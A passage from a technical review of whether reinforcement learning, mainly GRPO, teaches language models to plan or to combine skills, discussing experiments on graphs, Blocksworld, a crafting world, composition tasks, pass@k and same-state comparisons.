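where p(k) is the chance that a path through *k* turns out valid. Take a base model that picks B 60% of the time, C 10%, and an impossible move 30%, and suppose that B and C now both lead reliably to the target. With λ = 1, the impossible move still gets about 14%. With λ = 0.2 it gets 0.3%. In both cases C stays at one-sixth of B's probability, so the penalty protects C from disappearing but also keeps it from catching up.

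The experiments show the same trade-off. When reinforcement learning included pairs new to the model, a strong penalty made them harder to learn, but without a penalty the model forgot pairs it had learned during SFT. A very weak penalty worked best. A model can still lose some diversity with a penalty in place. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses diversity collapse when the objective includes a KL term.

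### Q-learning and the Blocksworld check

Q-learning learns a value for each move, which is the reward the move brings immediately plus the value of the best move after it. With only an outcome reward, its accuracy on the 100-node graph fell to almost zero.

The failure occurs because the model can write a node that has no edge from the current one, and the only consequence is that the path counts as invalid at the end. The learned value of moving to a node C is then the best value available at C, regardless of where the move started. The scores no longer reflect which edges exist, and for a given target, every next node except the target ends up with the same score.

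Process rewards fix this by giving the model +1 for reaching the target and −1 for using an edge that doesn't exist. The score of each possible next node, other than the target, then settles at 1 if the node is adjacent to the current one and can reach the target, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. In the five-node graph, a model at A heading for D scores C at 1, B at 0 and E at −1. Equally good moves get equal scores, so the model keeps producing varied paths.

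Wang and colleagues report better test accuracy for Q-learning than for policy gradient. Q-learning had an advantage, though, because it received feedback on every edge, while policy gradient received one number per path. The proof that Q-learning converges requires the model to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, and there are a million of these for 100 nodes.

A stateful environment might reduce the need for process rewards. It would reject an impossible move and leave the model where it was. If later rewards count slightly less, the wasted turn lowers the value of that move without a separate score for the move.

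The same researchers then tested Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and each arrangement became a node. The SFT data contained 50,000 paths, which covered every pair of arrangements and included every legal move at least once. Some of the rarer moves were still missing from the SFT model's weights. Policy gradient recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all.

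This confirms that reward training can improve a model's record of which moves are legal. It doesn't test planning on new problems, because the researchers held back no pairs and measured the weights instead of accuracy. Each arrangement was also a single arbitrary token. A pretrained model told that the red block is on the grey one can use what it has learned about stacking, while this model had to learn 73 unrelated symbols.

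### The contextual-bandit argument

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) find a similar link between reward training and SFT but draw a more sceptical conclusion. They argue that the usual single-turn training of language models reduces to a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a situation, picks one option and gets a reward, and the choice doesn't affect what comes next. The question is the situation, and each complete answer is one of an enormous number of options.

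The argument assumes that the state consists only of the prompt and the tokens the model has written, so writing a token changes nothing else, and that training spreads the final reward evenly over the whole answer. Under these assumptions, and ignoring the KL penalty and the limits on update size, GRPO raises the probability of every token in correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in incorrect ones. This is close to filtered iterative SFT, in which a model answers questions, a checker sorts the answers, and the model trains on the result before trying again.

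They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | Countdown, 0.5 billion | Countdown, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.2% | 37.7% | 71.4% |
| Filtered SFT, correct answers only | 75.0% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Filtered SFT, correct and incorrect answers | 76.4% | 37.9% | 65.9% |

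The methods perform similarly on GSM8K. On Countdown, the larger model scored 18 points higher with GRPO than with training on correct answers alone, while the smaller model scored lower with GRPO. Including incorrect answers closes most of the larger model's gap, but training a model to make those answers less likely is not imitation in the ordinary sense. The equivalence therefore comes partly from using the term "SFT" more broadly than usual.

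Samineni and colleagues suggest that such training may only refine abilities the base model already has. Whether that is true in the five-node graph depends on what counts as already having an ability. Before reinforcement learning, the model produced the route through C in 1% of attempts, so in one sense it could already find the route. But it got from C to E only one time in five, by guessing. Training could make it reliable, which is a real gain in what the model can do, even though each update only copied a successful attempt.

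### What changes when an environment replies

All of those experiments were single-turn. In a stateful task, the assumption that transitions are deterministic fails because part of what the model reads next comes from the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe the next state as drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and action. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) likewise argues that user replies and tool outputs break the assumption.

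Besides randomness, it matters when the model gets the information it needs. The corridor is deterministic and its map shows everything from the start, so a model could write all seven commands at once and do just as well. Choosing a route there is like choosing one option from a menu. Now suppose the map shows which door leads out only after the character reaches square 1, and either door is equally likely. A fixed list of commands that commits to one door works half the time, while a model that reads the map on arrival before choosing a door can get out every time.

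The bandit description therefore fails when the environment's reply contains something the model needs and could not have worked out beforehand. This happens in ALFWorld, where the model can't know what a cupboard holds until it looks. The description fits Sokoban, even over many turns, because the result of each move can be worked out in advance. Sokoban can still be a good test of planning, since finding a good sequence of moves may take foresight.

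The assumption that rewards are spread evenly still holds whenever one outcome reward covers the whole trajectory. The environment's replies affect how likely a trajectory is, but training changes only the model's own choices, and all the choices in an attempt still get the same advantage. So multi-turn GRPO still trains the model to copy its successes and discourages failures. The copied choices now include responses to observations, such as "the map shows the exit on the left, so go left". Researchers can drop the assumption by giving each turn its own reward, as *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) does.

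As in the corridor, the errors from even credit partly cancel across a group. Sullivan and Koller (2025) make this precise in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proving that when attempts begin with identical text, a common form of GRPO in effect gives the shared part its own reward, equal to the average result of those attempts. Suppose two of eight corridor attempts succeed, and both successes are among four attempts that begin with *take*, *right*, *right*. The shared moves get two pushes of +1.73 and two of −0.58, for an average of +0.58. A step reward equal to the four attempts' 50% success rate would give the same figure. The overlap ends at the first token that differs, so attempts with varied written reasoning may share very little.

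Without any overlap, the right moves still get credit on average, but more slowly. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) separates critical turns, where the choice affects the reward, from routine turns, where it doesn't. Routine turns contribute nothing to the average update but add noise to each one. If ρ is the share of turns that are critical, the disadvantage of spreading a single reward across all turns, compared with scoring every turn perfectly, grows as 1/√ρ. If critical turns fall from one in four to one in a hundred, the gap becomes five times as large. Results in a purpose-built environment closely matched this prediction, though the proof assumes that routine choices make no difference at all.

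### From one-layer models to pretrained ones

Results about a one-layer model on a fixed graph can't establish the limits of SFT in larger networks, and they are a poor guide to what a pretrained model learns from demonstrations. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained deeper transformers, without reinforcement learning, on a fixed graph with many branches from a central node. The training data contained every edge in the graph, but full paths for only some branches. The models still found complete paths along the other branches, even in very large graphs. Their internal representations also reflected distances between nodes that had never appeared together in training, which simple co-occurrence can't explain.

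A fixed graph also can't show whether a model has learned a method that works on new graphs. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put a new graph in every prompt. Each graph consists of two separate chains with their edges listed in arbitrary order, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting node. They prove that an outcome reward can teach a one-layer model to follow the chain step by step, including chains longer than those in training, as long as the training includes enough easy examples. If every example is hard, the model barely changes, even when training time grows exponentially with chain length.

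A similar pattern appeared in a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on arithmetic problems in which variables depend on one another. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on those problems, while training on a mixture of easy and hard problems gave 96.2%. A mixture without the hardest third of the difficulty levels still gave 91.6%.

Rewarding final answers can teach a model a procedure that works on new problems. An analysis of a fixed graph could not have shown this. Following a chain isn't planning, though, because each node has only one way forward and the model never has to compare options. The prompt also contains everything the model needs, whereas in a household task the current observation may not show which cupboards the model has already searched. A theory in which only the target and the current node matter therefore leaves out the memory that such tasks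 require.

A perfect score on new source-target pairs would not show that a model plans, whatever its size, because it would get the same score by looking up paths in complete tables of edges and reachable nodes. To distinguish planning from lookup, a test would need a change like the red key in the corridor, such as deleting the edge from B to E after training and telling the model about the deletion.

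## Experiments with models trained from scratch on known data

Researchers can't easily tell what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model, because the model was trained on a large part of the internet and companies rarely publish a full list of the texts. Suppose a pretrained model starts walking past the near door in the corridor after GRPO. It may have learned to compare where the two doors lead. Or its pretraining data may have included hundreds of text adventures in which the first door is a trap, and GRPO only made the model more likely to follow that pattern. Low success before GRPO doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a model can learn a solution in pretraining and still rarely produce it.

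Researchers can remove this doubt by starting with random parameters and generating all the training data themselves. They then know whether the data included a ten-step solution, and they can add or remove such solutions and train again. However, the model is tiny, and its training data covers only an artificial world.

### A crafting world

Men and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters only on crafting tasks. The stateful environment has three domains (fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly). Each domain has 200 item categories on five levels, and recipes for making higher-level items from lower-level ones. A task gives the model a target, an inventory padded with useless items, and the category of each item, but not the recipes, which the model must already have learned. On each turn the model picks items to combine, and the environment returns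 either a new item or the message "You get nothing." The model has at most 20 turns per task.

Short tasks have a horizon of one to five crafting steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The test tasks combine familiar items in ways that don't appear in the training data.

Men and colleagues compared a model that outputs its next action directly with one that writes out some reasoning first. To make a star elixir, for example, the reasoning model writes that the recipe takes a ruby matrix and a unicorn matrix, and that neither is in the inventory. A ruby matrix takes nymph gel and quartz solution, which are also missing. Nymph gel takes a mithril nugget and sylph thread. Both are in the inventory, so the model combines those first.

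Writing out these state changes raised average success on short tasks from 89.5% to 98.9%, and raised it by 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 45.8 on long ones. The model without reasoning learned its training tasks faster, but levelled off much lower on new tasks.

This reasoning comes close to planning as Bush and colleagues define it. The model lays out future actions, predicts what each will produce, and bases its next step on the result, although in this example it follows a single route and doesn't compare it with another. The experiment shows that a very small network can learn this method and benefit from it, much as SPA's models benefited from predicting the next board. But the model learned it by imitating worked solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach the method.

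The length of the worked solutions mattered a great deal. Men and colleagues measured pass@8, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of eight attempts. They warn that a low score doesn't prove the model lacks the ability. A model pretrained only on short tasks scored 93% on short tasks, 0.8% on middle ones and 0% on long ones. If it had learned a general method of working back from the target, it should have solved a fair number of six-step tasks. It may have failed partly because longer tasks also need longer reasoning than it had ever written.

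A model trained on all the middle tasks and no long ones scored 2.7% pass@8 on long tasks. Adding 5% of the available long examples to that training data raised the score to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

### Planning patterns and planning knowledge

To explain what reinforcement learning can change, Men and colleagues distinguish planning patterns from planning knowledge. A pattern is the outline of the reasoning, such as naming the target, recalling its recipe, checking the inventory and then acting. Knowledge is the content, such as the fact that mithril and sylph thread make nymph gel. They express the difference as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

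I(T; P) = H(P) − H(P | T)

Here T is the task, P is the pattern, and H is uncertainty. The same outline works for almost every task, so knowing the task reveals little about the pattern, and the mutual information I(T; P) is low. The right recipe depends heavily on the task, so the mutual information between task and knowledge is high. An update that favours a good pattern on one task therefore helps on many others, while an update that corrects a recipe helps only on tasks that use that recipe.

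They then pretrained models on three mixtures of good and poor examples. A good example contains step-by-step reasoning and the best action, while a poor one has a worse action and no step-by-step reasoning (one reads "Direct selection from current inventory"). After pretraining, they trained each model with GRPO on alchemy tasks and rewarded it only for making the target.

For comparison, Men and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, where the student model makes its own attempts and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a stronger teacher model. The table gives average success over all domains and horizons, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

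| Pretraining examples | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.29% | +0.10 | −0.09 | −1.09 |
| Half poor | 26.13% | +10.03 | +12.34 | +15.12 |
| Two-thirds poor | 15.19% | +7.39 | −1.58 | +18.59 |

Men and colleagues divide these results into three regions. With only good examples, GRPO is unnecessary because all the patterns work about equally well. With half poor examples, it is effective because some patterns earn far more reward than others. With two-thirds poor examples and long tasks, it is unsupported, meaning that better patterns exist in the model but the training fails to bring them out.

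In the effective region, GRPO also improved performance in domains where it had not been applied. Training on long alchemy tasks raised success on short tasks from 75% to 87% in alchemy, from 61% to 69% in farming and from 68% to 78% in electronics. Because recipes differ between domains, this result would be expected if the model had learned to prefer a good pattern.

Men and colleagues attribute the failure on long tasks to credit assignment, since a long attempt mixes good and bad actions under a single reward. But a lack of successes to reinforce may be enough to explain it. Before GRPO, the model with half poor examples succeeded in 0.94% of its attempts at long test tasks, while the model with two-thirds poor examples failed in all 3,840. Men and colleagues also found that GRPO's updates vanished in some runs as the share of poor actions grew. GRPO on short tasks did help the weaker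 model, raising its success rate on middle tasks from almost zero to 5%.

Distillation avoids the problem because the teacher provides a training signal at every token, whether or not the attempt succeeds. But it needs a teacher that can already do the tasks (here with 100% success), so its results aren't evidence that a model can discover planning by trial and error. Distillation also narrowed the range of things the student tried. For the model whose training data included half poor examples, training on long tasks raised average pass@8 by 10.7 points with GRPO and by 2.4 points with distillation.

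Knowledge was much harder to change. Men and colleagues used distillation to train the same model on middle alchemy tasks, with a teacher that made the same items using different but equally valid recipes. Success on those tasks fell from 13% to 6%, whereas a teacher that used the student's own recipes raised it to 42%. The student learned the outline of the reasoning early, then got worse at its old recipes without properly learning the new ones. This is only indirect evidence about GRPO, which has no teacher to impose a different recipe.

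Recovery from errors explains little of the distilled models' success, since Men and colleagues found that hardly any of the models' successful attempts contained a wrong step. The most natural reading of the GRPO result is that training made the model reason ahead more often by strengthening a routine it had already learned from examples. On this reading, the model became more of a planner, because it now works back from the target where it used to grab items from the inventory, but it didn't learn a new method.

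### Can reinforcement learning combine separate skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce a method that the training examples never contained. They usually test this with composition. A model learns two skills separately, and the researchers see whether reinforcement learning gets it to apply one skill to the result of the other. The main experiments are single-turn, and most start from pretrained models, often with invented functions or symbols to limit the help from pretraining.

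Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach composition. They first taught a model string functions, such as reversing or repeating a string, under meaningless names like func_16. They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the output of nested calls, where one function acts on the output of another.

Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to nest them. When they added problems with two nested functions, the model learned to nest functions and could solve problems nested more deeply than any in its training. The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, as long as the model had already learned that game's basic operations.

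*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also tests rejection fine-tuning (filtered SFT on correct answers only). Training with this method on the same two-function problems did not produce the same generalisation.

Researchers broadly agree that practising the parts of a task separately isn't enough to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. Training on single operations barely improved performance on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, whereas training on sequences improved it and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate maths skills after reinforcement learning, but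 the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once.

The dispute is about what happens when training does include combined problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result they describe as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. They gave a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems modulo 11, in which symbols such as e7 stood for numbers that were reassigned in each problem. Some problems were chains, where the answer to one part goes into the next. GRPO on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if SFT had included two-part chains, but none if SFT had included no chains, even though the model had the separate skills.

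The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues' training included problems with two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' GRPO problems started at three parts. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one, which is less likely on longer chains. Suppose a model that hasn't learned to combine skills passes a result from one part to the next correctly one time in ten, and makes no other mistakes. It then completes a two-part chain in 10% of attempts and a five-part chain in 0.01%.

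In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this condition with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, modulo ten. Qu taught three pretrained models to carry out each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also received 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. All versions then had the same GRPO training on problems with two to four operations. The table shows single-attempt success rates before and after GRPO.

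| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without combined examples, no model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each before GRPO. Two of the models gained nothing from GRPO. Gemma did improve, so it seems to be an exception, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO. Successes may have been as rare as one in 20,000 attempts, and GRPO still built on them. Qu found these successes only after seeing the result, so this explanation is post hoc.

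A failure in program writing fits the same account. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned models on one-step programs, then sampled 512 programs for each of 500 two-step tasks. None of the programs was correct. After training with GRPO, the models still solved at most 1% of such tasks in 64 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine separate skills reliably, as Yuan and colleagues argue, but the sceptics are right that it often fails when the model can't combine them at all beforehand. The outcome depends on whether the training problems include some that the model occasionally solves. In practice, that depends on the smallest combination in the training set, whether earlier examples included any combinations, and how many attempts the researchers can run.

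### New shortcuts and looking ahead

New behavior is easiest to see emerging in a model trained from scratch. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer on sequences of symbol rewrites. One rule, for example, lets the model replace dff with b. Because they wrote all the rules, they could check every step the model took.

In the GRPO stage, the model had to reduce a string to the correct single symbol within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the final symbol and the output format. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on all but the easiest of the five difficulty levels, so the model needed shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data.

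The model learned to combine two rules into one step. For example, given the rules that ae becomes c and bc becomes a, it learned to turn bae directly into a. It also learned to apply two independent rules at once. Before GRPO, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after GRPO, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

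The one-step shortcuts began to spread around training iteration 5,000 and overtook single rules at about 12,500. Qu's GRPO runs lasted only 150 updates, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' lasted 500 to 1,000. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and batches differ. Still, some of the negative results might have been different after longer training, although it wouldn't help a model that never succeeds.

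Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how it treats invalid shortcuts. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and three failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the whole successful attempt, including the invalid rewrite. GRPO compares the rates, one in four among successes and three in four among failures, and makes the rewrite less likely. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, also found that GRPO did better than SFT on several tests of composition. Their supervised models relied too heavily on combinations common in training.

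Abdulsalam and colleagues' result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that pretraining never demonstrated, but weaker evidence that it teaches planning. A model that goes from `bae` to `a` in one step has stopped writing down the intermediate state. The shortcut saves tokens, but the model could use it without considering where else the string might lead.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' other experiments involve choosing between methods, which is closer to planning but still doesn't require it. Some of their problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards, and others ask for the unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. A model that had learned both methods initially chose between them at random. GRPO raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47% to 96%, mostly by teaching it which method to use. A model that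 knew only the backward method improved from 39% to 96% on problems suited to that method and stayed at 12% on the rest. As in the crafting world, GRPO was good at teaching a model to choose among methods it had already learned from examples. The model can make this choice from the wording of the problem, without predicting how either method will turn out.

Countdown requires more foresight. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used GRPO to train pretrained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The smallest model then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts.

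A longer puzzle may just need more of the same steps, so Park and colleagues also tested new arrangements of the same length. They removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training set, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could already write expressions with this pattern, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them. Training therefore taught the model when to use a pattern it could already produce.

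Park and colleagues then compared solutions by the position of the hardest part, which combines three of the four numbers. This part comes first in (A − B/C)/D, but in A/(B − C/D) the model has to write "A divided by" before it, and so needs some idea of what the three-number part will equal. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time when its answer had the first shape and 61% when it had the second. These figures average over all four-number patterns whose last operation is a division between a three-number part and a single number.

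The same two figures were 77% and 76% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 83% and 80% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These results cast doubt on Park and colleagues' view that the gap, which they call a lookahead bottleneck, is a fundamental barrier. The models can also try out expressions in their reasoning before answering, so the order of the symbols in the answer may not be the order they were found in. Still, the gap in the smallest model is a warning that GRPO can raise overall success while problems that need foresight lag behind.

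### From synthetic worlds to pretrained models

Of these experiments, only the one by Men and colleagues combines a model trained from scratch with a stateful environment, but the environment's replies give the model little information. The model has to read the name of each new item, but if it knows the recipes it can work out its category in advance. The crafting world has no action like opening a cupboard to find out what is inside.

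Some of the findings have held up outside the synthetic tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on simplifying logical circuits. After GRPO training, the model produced valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of simplification that the training had never required. In tool-calling tasks, He and colleagues found preliminary signs that practising whole sequences helps with single operations more than practising single operations helps with whole sequences. But both results concern composition, and neither shows a model comparing possible futures.

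Any model trained with GRPO and an outcome reward should need occasional success to learn, because of how GRPO computes its updates. The exact thresholds may not carry over to pretrained models. A 100-million-parameter model trained without nine-step solutions fails at nine steps, but a pretrained model's data includes many recipes, repair manuals and game guides, so it will usually have seen some long examples. It will also have learned many poor patterns along with the good ones, and GRPO helped most in the crafting world when the model had learned such a mix.

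The 1.5-billion-parameter model that went from 4.1% to 72.8% on ALFWorld with GRPO probably started in that situation. It succeeded often enough at the start for GRPO to reinforce those successes. Men and colleagues' results make it plausible that much of the gain came from more consistent use of household routines that were already in its pretraining text. Nobody can confirm this from its training data, so the evidence has to come from comparing the model's behavior before and after reinforcement learning.

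## Comparing trained and untrained models by repeated sampling and at identical states

Researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning in two main ways. They can give both versions many attempts at each task and check whether the trained one solves any that the untrained one never does. They can also put both versions in the same state and compare their next actions. The second method gives more direct evidence about planning because it examines the model's choices, not only its results.

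### Repeated attempts at single-turn tasks

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, such as the pass@8 score in the crafting world. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is large, the model gets almost full credit even for problems it rarely solves.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

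Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 821 olympiad-level maths problems.

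| Training | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in the single-attempt score came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, the single-attempt score rose by about three more points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

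The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had not. On a 30-problem contest, the base model solved 23 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of samples per problem they tested.

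When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a maths task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model eventually reached a perfect pass@k. Random guessing would have about a 99% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems that the base model solved, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning, so luck explains little of their result.

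A second problem is that pass@k at large k barely rises when a model gets better at problems it can already sometimes solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.) Training can make the model solve such a problem far more reliably without raising its pass@256, but it can easily lower pass@256 on other problems. When they followed individual problems through training, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so average pass@256 can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

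*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where the base model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often. Training tends to make that wrong answer more likely, though it helps on problems where the most common answer is already correct.

These results don't settle whether training teaches planning. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a solution, not how it picks that solution, so a high pass@k doesn't show that the base model plans. In the corridor, a player that picked among the five commands at random would produce the seven-turn solution once in 78,125 attempts on average, and would have an even chance of getting out at least once in about 54,000 attempts. If training makes a model reliably choose a solution that it previously found only by chance, the model may have learned to plan.

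### Adding a turn budget

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might let models learn what single-turn training had not taught them. Such tasks also limit the number of turns in each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore proposed pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. To estimate it for a task, they run n attempts with that turn budget, count the successes c_T, and calculate

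pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. If two of eight attempts at the corridor succeed, then for k = 4 the fraction is 15/70 and the estimate is about 0.79. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Limiting the number of turns can reveal differences between models that extra attempts can't. In the red-key version of the corridor, for example, a model that relies on recovery never escapes within 12 turns, however many attempts it is given.

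Zhai and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and a search tool that returned the best match for the model's query. Some questions, such as those comparing two named people, needed two independent searches. For others, one search depended on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first had to find out who directed the film.

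They trained one copy of the model with GRPO on 200 questions, half of each type, and a second copy with SFT on worked solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The maths problems are a control, since neither copy was trained on maths.

| Test questions | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
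|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions with dependent searches, the GRPO model solved five that the untrained model never solved, and failed to solve one that the untrained model did. For the SFT model, those counts were three and seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but only on tasks with dependent steps.

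The numbers are too small to support the first claim. An exact paired test uses only the questions that one model solved and the other did not, and these split 5 to 1. If training made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 14/64 (p ≈ 0.22). The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that GRPO missed, which gives p = 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

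This is reasonable evidence that GRPO worked better than SFT on these questions, though it comes from one training run of each kind. Zhai and colleagues' confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because they come from redrawing attempts at the same 100 questions. A version of the GRPO model saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the untrained model. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all 64 about half the time.

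The claim about dependent steps has less support. On questions with independent searches, the GRPO model also gained five and lost one. With a budget of one search, the untrained model solved 67 of the questions that supposedly needed two, and the GRPO model solved 71. The GRPO model led by four questions whether the budget was one search or five, so a better ability to chain searches can't explain the lead.

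There is some evidence that training changed how the model used what it found. On the five newly solved questions, the untrained model usually retrieved the right first paragraph but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name, whereas the GRPO model copied the right name into its next search. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift towards strategies that the untrained model already had.

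This result would be weak evidence of planning even with larger numbers. Searching doesn't change the ten paragraphs, and the same query always returns the same one. A poor search wastes a turn but doesn't prevent a later search, whereas unlocking the near door uses up the key. The model has to identify which information it has found and which it still needs, but it doesn't have to compare where different actions lead.

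### The same state, before and after training

Zhu and colleagues used environments where actions have lasting effects, including FrozenLake and a programming task in which the model submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. They also used tasks with tool calls and database queries. In all four, models trained with GRPO stayed ahead of their base models with up to 128 attempts at each task, the opposite of the pattern in single-turn maths.

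The lead depended heavily on the number of turns allowed. The next table shows the share of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, given either a quarter of the maximum number of turns or all of them. The prompt included the number of turns left.

| Environment | Quarter of the turns: base | Quarter: GRPO | All turns: base | All: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
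| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Tool calls | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With few turns, the trained model did no better than the untrained model in any environment and clearly worse at programming. Some FrozenLake maps and tool tasks are impossible to finish in so few turns, but both models scored well below the highest score possible within that limit.

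To find out why, Zhu and colleagues collected states from the middle of attempts, half from each model's attempts, and had each model choose a next action 16 times from each state. On FrozenLake, with slipping turned off, they could calculate the exact value of every move. A move's value is the eventual reward if every later move is the best one available, reduced a little for each turn taken. A model that chooses actions for their later consequences should pick high-value moves. For programming, they scored each submitted program by the share of tests it passed.

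The trained model made better choices than the base model at only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states. Some of the remaining states may be ties, but the average quality of its choices was also no higher than the base model's. During the programming run, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the quality of single actions at a fixed set of states fell by 0.097.

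The result reversed after an error. To create errors in FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move and kept the new state if the character ended up farther from the goal. For programming, they had a smaller model damage a program until it passed fewer tests.

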